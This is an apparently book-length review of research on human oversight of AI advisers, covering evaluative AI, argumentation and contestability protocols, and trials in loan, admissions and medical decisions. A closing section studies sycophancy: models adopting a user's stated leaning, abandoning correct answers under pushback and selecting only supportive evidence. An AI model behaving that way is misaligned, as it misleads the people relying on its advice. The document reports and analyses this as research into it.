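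Questioning may make people suspicious. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) tested a browser extension that detects fallacies in online text and helps readers question it. The 18 participants became more attentive to the comments they read in a forum, but also more cynical about them. The extension's language model detected fallacies with 84% accuracy on average, so some of the prompts to be critical would have been mistaken. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, recommends questions of this kind, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that designers should test them with the system's users.

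### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller proposes a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI. The person chooses a hypothesis, and the system gives her the evidence for and against it, normally without recommending anything. She can then ask about another hypothesis, or compare any two. An ordinary explanation supports the machine's choice and tells her little about why a different choice might be right.

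He illustrates this with the diagnosis of a skin lesion. The system highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions, without choosing one as the answer. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The system then lists the evidence for this diagnosis (the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour), and the doctor weighs both and decides. In the database case, the agent would present several possible nights with points for and against each, and the manager would not have to argue against a recommendation to get Sunday considered.

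Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Towards the New XAI*. They generated the points for and against with a method called weight of evidence, which compares how likely a finding is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. If a symptom appears in 60% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it, the ratio is three, so the symptom counts in favour of the disease. A ratio below one counts against it. The method takes the logarithm of the ratio, so evidence in favour is positive and evidence against is negative.

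People who received this evidence decided more accurately than those who received a recommendation, or an explanation alone, and they relied less on the machine. They were also slightly more likely than the recommendation group to under-rely on it, but their higher accuracy suggests that the benefit outweighed this drawback. In a less favourable experiment, summarised by Fischer and colleagues, Cabitza and colleagues showed doctors evidence for and against a diagnosis. The evidence did little to improve the doctors' accuracy but made them more confident in their final decisions.

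The model still influences the decision when it gives no recommendation. If the system leaves the right diagnosis off its shortlist, the doctor may never ask about it. The evidence can also be wrong, and a language model can write a plausible case for almost any option. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, found that people made better decisions with AI help in every design they tested, including one that gave explanations without recommendations. They left open how well that design works when the AI makes mistakes.

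Miller also acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach takes more effort than accepting or rejecting an answer. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, similarly describes it as a better fit for fields such as medicine and law. These are roughly the decisions that deserve a conversation anyway, so an overseer who follows the six steps and has enough time might ask for the evidence on each option before asking which one the model prefers.

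### Giving the model a role

A model can also follow instructions on how to behave during a conversation. Guiducci, Saulle and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogical AI for Cognitive Bias Mitigation in Medical Diagnosis*, built a prototype called Diagnostic Dialogue that gives GPT-4o three roles. The Framework Coach leads a doctor from the facts to possible diagnoses and then to evaluating them. The Socratic Guide asks probing questions without offering new information. The Red Team Partner presents an alternative to the doctor's main idea. The software chooses a role according to whether the doctor has asserted a conclusion, expressed uncertainty or asked for an analysis. It also retrieves passages from the patient's records and from medical guidelines, so that the model can base its objections on them.

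In one case, a doctor was certain that a patient's bleeding came from an accident at home. ChatGPT called the diagnosis "very solid". Diagnostic Dialogue asked how a simple injury would explain such severe bleeding, and mentioned the patient's medication and recent operation. In another case, a doctor suspected Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder of the peripheral nerves. Diagnostic Dialogue pointed out that a reflex in the patient's foot suggested damage to the brain or spinal cord, and the doctor changed the diagnosis.

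These examples show what a useful challenge looks like, but not how often the system provides one. Guiducci and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and did not measure diagnostic accuracy. They also gave ChatGPT each message in a fresh session, while their own system could draw on the last ten turns.

Assigning a model a role does not guarantee that it will behave accordingly, either. Later in the second case, the doctor mentioned that the patient had worked as a mechanic and asked whether there could be a connection. The system, now labelled the Red Team Partner, reported a strong link between industrial solvents and nerve damage, and concluded that this supported a toxic cause. The link may be real, but the system confirmed the doctor's suggestion when its role was to challenge it. An overseer who assigns a model the role of critic should still check whether it performs that role.

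### Rules for a shared inquiry

Instructions to a model are loose, and some researchers want exact rules for what each side may say and what follows from it. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose different rules for inquiry and persuasion. In a persuasion dialogue, each side builds its own arguments and may not attack them. In an inquiry, participants can combine what they know into a single argument, and each may attack its own arguments. An agent following the inquiry rules could raise objections to its own plan.

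The rules use templates for common kinds of argument. The template for recommending an action is "in circumstances *S*, doing *A* will achieve goal *G* and so promote value *V*". In the database case, the disk is filling up (*S*), so moving the database tonight (*A*) will provide enough space (*G*) and keep the service reliable (*V*). This template comes with sixteen critical questions, including whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action damages some other value. The manager's promise is an answer to the question about other values.

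A procedure then works out which arguments to accept. Suppose A is the argument for moving tonight, and the promise to the Australian customer gives an argument B that attacks A. Nothing attacks B, so the procedure accepts B and rejects A. If somebody then points out that the customer can use a copy of the database during the move, this gives an argument C that attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the procedure now rejects B and accepts A again.

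Preferences also matter, because an attack fails if the attacked argument ranks above the attacking one. If the manager ranks the risk of a full disk above the promise, A survives B even without C. The agent can then ask why she ranks them that way. In the scheme of Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, once it asks, her conclusion doesn't count as established until she gives a reason.

The aim is to guarantee that the dialogue establishes a claim exactly when the claim follows from what the participants have put forward or, in a stronger version, from everything they believe. The stronger version assumes that they are honest and put forward every relevant argument the rules allow. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider this reasonable for partners in an inquiry, though they note that few formal models of inquiry have such guarantees so far. Honesty and completeness are a lot to assume of a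 language model. If the agent omits an objection, the dialogue can look orderly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A false statement about the backup will also stand unless someone challenges it.

*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler set of rules with a real model. Each message contains an answer, an explanation and one of four labels. The sender chooses the label by comparing the other side's answer and explanation with its own.

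| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Answers agree | Ratify | Revise or refute |
| Answers disagree | Revise or refute | Reject |

"Revise" means the sender has changed its answer or explanation, and "refute" means it keeps both. A participant may reject only after a minimum number of messages, and until then must revise or refute. The exchange ends when both sides ratify, when one rejects, or when it reaches a message limit, which was ten in the tests. The protocol counts an exchange as intelligible to a participant if that participant ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects.

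Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 20 X-rays and planned the synthesis of 20 drug molecules under these rules. When a database of expert answers took the human's place, the exchange was intelligible to both sides for 19 of the X-rays and 18 of the molecules. Two chemists then worked through the molecules with the model, and the figures were 19 and 17. But the definition does not require either side to be right, so exchanges would count as fully intelligible to a model that revised its answer after every objection.

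Mestha and colleagues recognise part of this problem. In the database tests, the model revised its answer only if the change improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. The tests with chemists had no such check, so the model could accept the human's message without performing any better. The labels still give an overseer a convenient way to record who changed position and when. If the agent revises its recommendation, she should find out which new fact or argument prompted the change.

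### Decisions a person can contest

In an ordinary conversation, the manager can refute one of the agent's reasons and still not know whether the recommendation depended on it. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by having a language model produce the arguments and the relations between them, and a formal procedure compute the decision from those. A person who thinks an argument is mistaken can contest it, and the procedure can recompute the result. The paper defines formal properties that such a system should have for a challenge to count, and tests the method on deciding whether claims are true.

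In this procedure, unlike in a chat, the arguments on the screen alone determine the decision. If the overseer removes the argument that traffic is lowest at two in the morning and the recommendation is still to move tonight, she knows that it did not depend on that argument and can turn to the ones that matter.

The model still chooses which arguments to include, and the procedure cannot show why it chose them or whether they are true. If the manager accepts the argument that a backup exists, the system will correctly calculate a decision from it, but the orders since Monday will still be missing.

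## What trials found when people could question an AI adviser

In a trial with loan applications, people who could question an AI adviser accepted more of its mistakes than people who saw only its recommendation. But people who argued with an AI in a trial on university admissions accepted fewer of its mistakes than those who read ordinary explanations. These results conflict less than they seem to, and later trials in medicine help show where such conversations fail.

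### Loan applications

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Participants read eleven facts about each applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history, and made a first decision alone. An AI then recommended a decision, and participants could change theirs. The AI was a conventional prediction program that was right about seven of the ten applicants. In a pilot, people without AI were right about 60% of the time.

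Everyone received the recommendation, but the five groups had different help in understanding it:

- The first group had no explanation.
- The second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including which facts counted most and what minimum change to the application would reverse the recommendation.
- The third could get the same explanations from a scripted chat, by choosing questions from buttons.
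- The fourth had a scripted chat that also steered them towards the three facts they had relied on in their first decision.
- The fifth could type any question to GPT-4, which chose among the same explanations and put them into words.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Chat about own reasons | Chat with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
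| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time in the study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.70, above every group's average. With explanations, people followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

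The clearest result is that people given explanations were less likely to rightly keep their own answer. The rate fell from 0.57 without explanations to 0.11 with GPT-4, and all four groups with explanations did significantly worse than the group without. The AI was wrong about only three applicants, so each person's score rests on at most three cases, but the difference between the groups is large. The evidence that explanations helped people accept right advice is weaker. Only the scripted chat did clearly better than no explanation, and the overall test did not meet the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

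The tests found no significant difference in understanding or trust between the scripted chats and the dashboard, although the paper's abstract says the chat led to better understanding and higher trust. The only significant difference in trust was in how understandable and predictable the AI seemed, and it was between people who had explanations and people who had none. The GPT-4 group did worse than the dashboard group on the paper's objective measure of understanding.

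According to the abstract, the language model also amplified over-reliance. The GPT-4 group kept right answers significantly less often than the dashboard group, but the difference from the scripted-chat group was not significant. The researchers added the GPT-4 group later, outside their preregistered plan. The trial is therefore good evidence that explanations increased over-reliance on this task, but weaker evidence that conversation made it worse.

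The chat about people's own reasons, which drew on Miller's evaluative AI, did not differ significantly from the ordinary scripted chat in its effect on trust or reliance. This is disappointing for Miller's proposal but does not fully test it, because participants still saw a recommendation, which he would normally leave out.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suspect that the cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something, such as a lock, works better than they do. In the loan task, a participant might learn that credit history counted most, feel that she now knows how the AI decides, and accept its recommendation for that reason. But she can know which fact counted most and still not know whether this applicant will repay. A chat that answers every question fluently could strengthen her feeling of understanding.

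The trial offers some support for this. Participants who felt the explanations had improved their understanding, or who found them more useful, were less likely to stick with a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong. But these are only correlations, and the trial did not measure the illusion. To do that, researchers would have to compare how well people think they understand the AI with how well they can explain it.

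One result fits the theory poorly. He et al. measured objective understanding by comparing the three facts a participant said had influenced her with the facts that most affected the AI's advice. Participants who scored well were more accurate overall, but they too were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. If over-reliance came only from false understanding, real understanding should have protected them. The measure may be at fault, since a participant who adopts the AI's reasons will score highly on it.

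Another, simpler reason may be that all five kinds of explanation described how the AI had reached its recommendation, and none supplied independent evidence about the applicant. The 61 people in the GPT-4 group typed 1,946 messages, about 40% of which were based on questions the system had suggested. In some of the others, they asked GPT-4 whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help only when they let a person verify the answer, we would expect little benefit from such a conversation, however long it went on.

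### University admissions

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) designed a conversation in which a person and an AI adviser discuss where they disagree. They analysed the answers of 153 people who had been admitted to an American graduate programme. Each person predicted whether a university would accept four fictional applicants. The AI's predictions came from a simple statistical model that was right for about 80% of applicants in general, but only for half of those in the study, because Ma and colleagues chose cases that were hard for both people and the model.

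One group worked alone. Another made a prediction, then saw the AI's prediction and how much each factor had contributed to it, and could revise. The third group deliberated with the AI:

1. The participant rates how much each factor, such as grades or recommendation letters, raises or lowers the applicant's chance of admission.
2. The AI shows its own rating of each factor beside hers.
3. The system points out where the ratings conflict, and asks her to justify her view or question the AI's.
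4. GPT-3.5 conducts the discussion, but takes its facts from the statistical model and its data. It can tell her, for example, how the applicant's grades compare with everyone else's.
5. She and the AI can each revise their ratings, and the overall predictions change to match.

| | Deliberation | Ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.598 | 0.524 |
| Over-reliance | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Under-reliance | 0.32 | 0.29 |
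| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

The differences in accuracy and over-reliance were significant but the difference in under-reliance was not, so people did not simply become suspicious of everything the AI recommended. The model added 11 percentage points to an applicant's chances for being from the United States and subtracted 4 for being from Asia, and 15 of the 48 people who deliberated noticed a bias of this kind. One of them asked the AI why it counted an engineering degree and Asian origin as negatives.

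People who deliberated with the AI were not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. The accuracy of those who worked alone fell between that of the people who deliberated and that of the people given ordinary explanations. Deliberation also moved people little towards the AI's predictions. Their median shift was less than a tenth of the distance between their first prediction and the AI's, compared with about half for people given ordinary explanations. Deliberation may have helped mainly by protecting people from a poor adviser, which is useful, but the result does not show that they learned much from the AI.

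With a better adviser, this protection would make people reject more correct advice. If they kept accepting right and wrong advice at the rates in the table, deliberation would lead to more correct decisions than ordinary explanations only until the AI was right about 86% of the time. At that point, both groups would be right in about 66% of cases, compared with about 86% if they had accepted every recommendation. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently with a better AI, but Ma and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold when the AI performs well.

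It is also unclear how much the discussion itself contributed. The people who deliberated had to put a number on every factor before they saw the AI's view, and they spent seven times as long on each decision. Either could have made them more careful even if GPT-3.5 had contributed nothing.

### How the AI revises its opinion

In this system the AI can change its mind about a factor during the discussion, according to a formula:

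new opinion = [(1 − *U*) × AI's opinion + *S* × person's opinion] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*).

*U* is the AI's uncertainty about its prediction, from 0 (certain) to 1. *S* is the strength of the person's argument, also from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 scores the argument on nine qualities, including clarity, logic, evidence and depth, and the system averages the scores to get *S*. The formula is a weighted average, so the AI moves further towards the person's view when it is less certain or when the person's argument is stronger.

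Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and the participant thinks they subtract 5. Her argument scores 0.6 and the AI's uncertainty is 0.4. Both opinions then have a weight of 0.6, so the AI's new opinion is halfway between them:

(0.6 × 13 + 0.6 × −5) ÷ 1.2 = +4.

The formula doesn't account for whether the participant is right. The AI drops to about +2 if she argues well enough to score 0.9, even if she is wrong, and stays at +8.5 if she expresses herself badly and scores 0.2, even if she is right. The marks for evidence and credibility may catch an obvious mistake, but only if GPT-3.5 detects it. Even an AI with no uncertainty would move halfway towards a person whose argument got full marks. A person can also win by persisting, because if the system applied the formula again to a second argument of the same strength, the AI in the first example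 would go from +4 to −0.5.

Eleven participants thought the AI changed its opinion too much, and 13 were unsure why or how it did so. One wondered whether his arguments had really persuaded it or whether it was "programmed to do so in response to my judgments". His doubt was justified, because a concession under this formula shows that an argument scored well, which is a poor reason to become more confident in that argument.

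### Why the two trials differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the trials' different comparison groups. The study by He and colleagues compared conversation with a bare recommendation and with a dashboard of explanations. Ma and colleagues compared it with ordinary explanations and with no AI at all. In the loan trial, ordinary explanations increased over-reliance. It is quite possible that explanations make people trust an AI too much and that a well-designed argument partly corrects this. The admissions trial had no group that received a bare recommendation, so it can't show whether deliberation is better than one.

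The conversations also had different purposes. Loan participants chose questions about the AI's reasoning, and only the fourth group's chat used the participants' own reasons. In the admissions trial, the system looked for disagreements and asked people to defend their view, which is hard to do without thinking about the case. The loan chats required people to read at least two explanations, which they could do without doubting anything.

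The accuracy of the AI matters too. Rejecting advice at random doesn't make a person less accurate on average if the advice is right half the time and her own guesses are no worse. It would have made her less accurate in the loan trial, where the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone about 60%. An intervention that makes people less willing to follow advice will therefore look better in the admissions trial than in the loan trial.

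Who answered first is a less likely explanation, since people in both trials committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. This evidently did not protect the loan participants from over-reliance. The trials did differ in who started the discussion, because the admissions system raised disagreements itself without waiting for a question.

### Chat against a written guide

A conversation may also add little if people can get the same information by reading. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues tested this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), with 42 people who predicted how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The researchers weakened the prediction model by training it on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as forecasting more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw charts of how each factor affected the forecast. Half could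 ask a language model for help reading the charts, and the other half had a fixed set of written questions and answers.

Participants first practised on sixteen cases with feedback. They then made predictions that counted towards a bonus, without the chat or the guide. The average error was about 101 rentals in the chat group and 98 in the guide group, against 121 for the model alone. The chat group correctly answered 50% of questions about how the model worked and 34% of questions about where it went wrong, and the guide group 47% and 31%. None of these differences between the groups was significant.

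Kruschel and colleagues call their results preliminary, but they are too confident in doubting that a larger sample would change them much. Their figures are compatible with the chat lowering the average error by around 10 rentals or raising it by around 15, and a reduction of 10 would be worthwhile. People also made only modest use of the help, and they no longer had it when their predictions counted, so the trial measured what they had learned from it, not how well they decide while using it. The trial had no group without help, so practice and feedback may explain why both groups beat the model.

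### When the public asks about symptoms

The largest of these trials concerned medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked what care they would need, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions they suspected. Some could talk to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website they trusted.

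When the models received the full description and worked without people, they named at least one relevant condition about 95% of the time and chose the right service 56% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 45%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a service and significantly worse at naming conditions.

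Such a result can come from a failure to ask or a failure to judge. A failure to ask leaves necessary information out of the conversation. For example, the operations manager might not mention the promise to the Australian customer, or might not ask who can log in to the new server. In a failure to judge, the conversation includes the information, but the person doesn't recognise its value or believes something false. The transcripts from the medical trial allow an estimate of how much each failure contributed.

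| | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full description | about 95% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a person | 66–73% |
| Person's final answer | under 35% |

The first drop, of roughly 25 points, came mostly from how people questioned the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those people mentioned further symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models' inconsistent answers also contributed. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

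The second drop is larger, and it happened after the model had named a right condition. The participants had a difficult choice to make, because the models suggested about two conditions per conversation and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were right, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. A person without medical training has few ways to tell a right suggestion from a wrong one, and two participants seem to have relied on how human or confident the model appeared.

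Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results did not show which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a reason to be cautious about other tests with simulated users, including the one in which Zhou and colleagues had a model play the customer for a new website.

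The participants only imagined having the symptoms, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms without prompting, which would prevent some of the failures to ask. It would also make fewer wrong suggestions. We do not know whether people would then accept the right suggestions, and Bean and colleagues do not assume they would.

### Doctors with a language model

Language models have not always helped doctors, even though doctors should be good at judging medical suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex diagnostic cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only the usual reference works scored 74%. The difference was not significant, though the trial did not rule out a benefit of up to 8 points. GPT-4 scored 92% when it worked on the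 cases alone.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, which would be a failure to ask. They also suggested that physicians stuck with their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, which would be failures to judge. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

The results were better for decisions about treatment. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review from 2026, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 percentage points in a trial with 92 participants and five patient-management cases. Physicians using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case. According to the review, this doesn't show that language models generally help more with treatment than with diagnosis, because the trials also differed in scoring, available information and how physicians used the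 model.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused Goh and colleagues' diagnostic cases and scoring but changed the conversation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's, set out where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Seventy doctors took part. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the doctors answered using ordinary resources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could revise after seeing its response.

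| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors with the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors with the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than doctors with ordinary resources. This design dealt with both kinds of failure, because the doctors pasted the whole case into the chat, so the model did not depend on their choice of what to mention, and the comparison showed them the disagreements. Everett and colleagues did not include a group with plain GPT-4, and their doctors had more experience with such tools than those in the earlier trial, so we can't conclude that a structured conversation succeeds where plain access to GPT-4 fails. The score for ordinary resources also comes from the answers that the doctors who consulted the AI second gave before consulting it, so part of their improvement may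 come from looking at the case again.

Free discussion may not have been the main source of the benefit. A third of the doctors who consulted the AI second asked it nothing after the required exchange, yet all of that third changed something in their answers. The AI also did some harm, as the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the AI-second group's cases but fell in 12. The trial found a benefit for the doctors but no complementarity, because neither group did better than the AI alone.

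The order of opinions affected the AI as well. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers evidently still influenced it. When it received them along with the case, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When it went first, its list included all three of a doctor's independent diagnoses in only 3%. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, although the groups did not differ significantly in their total scores.

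This does not mean that an overseer should read the AI's opinion before forming her own. The trial did not test the order recommended earlier, in which she writes down her answer but hides it from the model until the model has given its own. That order would give her an independent opinion to compare with hers, which the doctors who went second often did not get.

Participants in all of these medical trials received a written case that already contained the relevant facts, which a practising doctor has to find by questioning and examining the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) comes closer to real practice, with an AI that listens to a simulated consultation and makes suggestions while the doctor is still gathering information. That study, too, found signs of over-reliance.

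## When the model bends to the overseer's opinion

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 repeated all three of a doctor's diagnoses far more often when it saw them before giving its own. Some of this may have been sensible, since a doctor's opinion is evidence about the patient. It becomes sycophancy when the model gives the opinion more weight than the evidence behind it deserves. An overseer can meet this in several forms:

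- Agreeing with a stated leaning. The operations manager says she would rather wait until Sunday, and an agent that would otherwise have recommended tonight recommends Sunday.
- Dropping a right answer under pushback. The agent correctly warns that the backup is incomplete. She asks if it is sure, and it apologises and says the backup is fine.
- Choosing supportive evidence. She makes it clear that she hopes to go ahead tonight, and the agent mentions the low traffic and the shrinking disk but not the untested backup.

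Supportive evidence is the hardest form to notice, because she can check every point and find that all of them are true.

### How training encourages agreement

The usual explanation is that training rewards agreement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, describe research in which both people and preference models (programs that learn to predict people's ratings) gave higher ratings to replies that affirmed the user.

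Many people prefer an agreeable AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people talk to three unlabelled AI systems about personal topics. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming system. They were more likely to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging system were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. People who want advice about a server may have different priorities from people discussing personal topics.

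Shapira and colleagues think this explanation puts too much emphasis on approval. They took multiple-choice questions that four current models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models often followed the claim when it came from the user, and did so more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. It made little difference whether the prompt said the user would see the answer or only an independent grader would. If the models were following the claim only to win the user's approval, they should have followed it less often when the user would not see the answer.

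Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is an excess of a useful trait, a model's readiness to revise its answers in light of what it reads. When they disabled a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Ratings could still be the original cause, since a habit that a model acquires by pleasing raters could persist when there is nobody to please.

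### Yielding and justified changes of mind

An overseer wants an agent to change its answer when there is good reason to. It should reconsider tonight's move if the manager mentions the promise to the Australian customer, but not if she only repeats that she would prefer Sunday. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. An agent can reach the right answer by an unsupported guess or the wrong one from good evidence.

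Some tests of sycophancy don't make this distinction. SycEval (2025) challenges a model's answer and counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy, even a change from wrong to right. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on 400 questions, and it flagged 40 of the model's replies. The paper's own method cleared 20 of them. In nine, the model had corrected a mistake, and in eleven it had kept a right answer that the automatic grader misread. When an older grader judged the same answers, the test flagged 93 replies.

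*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a better test, in which the model receives one of several messages after its first answer. One message suggests a wrong answer and asks if the model is sure. Another supplies a reference note with genuine evidence, and a third presents the note's content as the user's own opinion. The test measures how often the model abandons a right answer under bare pressure, which should be low for a good adviser, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence, which should be high.

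Current models seem to have difficulty resisting an overseer's opinion while still accepting good corrections. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer in 21% of cases, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the same suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it in only 27% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 98%. The suggested answer was right in half the questions, so Opus 5 was also rejecting good corrections. Instructions not to be sycophantic made the models less likely to adopt suggestions from either the user or the credible source. An overseer who tells an agent not to simply agree with her should therefore make sure that it still responds to facts.

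### Why supportive evidence makes people surer

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that supportive evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational person. They imagine a Bayesian user, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world, when it has picked them to fit her guess.

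For example, in a small game, a hidden rule produces triples of even numbers from 2 to 20, in ascending order. The user considers two possible rules. "Any ascending even numbers" allows 120 triples, while "consecutive even numbers" allows only eight, such as 8-10-12. Suppose the broader rule is the true one and she starts by giving each rule a 50% probability.

1. She tells the chatbot that she thinks the rule is "consecutive".
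2. The chatbot picks a triple that fits her guess, say 8-10-12.
3. She works out how likely this triple was under each rule. A random choice from the eight consecutive triples would produce it one time in 8, and a random choice from all the triples one time in 120.
4. The triple is 15 times as likely under "consecutive", so she multiplies her odds by 15. They rise from 1 to 1 to 15 to 1, and she is now about 94% sure.
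5. She repeats her guess and gets another consecutive triple. Her odds rise to 225 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of a rule that is false.

Her calculation would be right if the triples were chosen at random from those that fit the true rule. But this chatbot would have given her a consecutive triple whichever rule was true, so the triple isn't evidence about the rule, and her odds should not have changed.

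The same process leaves the average belief of a large group unchanged. The users start out undecided, so suppose half of them guess "consecutive" and half guess the broader rule. Those who guess "consecutive" all get a consecutive triple and become 15/16 sure of "consecutive", the wrong rule. For the others, the chatbot draws from all 120 triples. One time in 15 the triple happens to be consecutive, and the user also becomes 15/16 sure of the wrong rule. Otherwise the triple rules "consecutive" out. The average belief in "consecutive" among these users is therefore 1/15 of 15/16, or 1/16. The average across both halves is one half, where the group began, although nearly every user is now much surer of one rule or the other. If an impartial chatbot drew from all 120 triples for everyone, the average belief in the wrong rule would fall to 1/16 after a single example.

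Batista and Griffiths prove this for any set of hypotheses. Write *p*(*h*) for the belief in a hypothesis *h* before the example, *p*(*d* | *h*) for the chance of seeing example *d* if *h* is true, and *P*(*d*) for the overall chance of *d* according to the users' beliefs. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after each example, and the average weights each new belief by how often the chatbot produces that example:

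average new belief in *h* = sum over all *d* of [*p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ *P*(*d*)] × *P*(*d*) = *p*(*h*).

The first *P*(*d*) is how common the users expect the example to be, and the second is how often the chatbot gives it. They are equal because the chatbot draws its examples from the users' guesses, so they cancel and only the old belief remains.

The proof assumes that users voice each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If each user instead stated only the rule she thought likelier, and most leaned towards the wrong rule, "consecutive", the chatbot would move the group's average belief further towards it.

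The operations manager could be misled in the same way. Suppose she says she expects the move to go smoothly, and the agent tells her about three earlier moves that did. If the agent had chosen those three at random, their success would be mildly reassuring. But if it chose them because they fit what she said, she learns only that at least three moves have gone well.

### A game with a hidden rule

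Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people with a version of a task the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence. The task lasted three rounds and ended with a final guess. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two.

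| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm every guess. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but they lost confidence in their wrong guesses, and people are less likely to act on a guess they doubt. The damage evidently did not depend on praise, since 11.8% of a fifth group found the rule while using a chatbot told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent.

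Showing people sequences that contradicted their guess helped them less than showing them random sequences. This may be because a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but can lead people to another narrow guess, such as "goes up by equal steps". An overseer may therefore do better to ask for all the past moves, or a few picked at random, than to ask the agent to argue against her.

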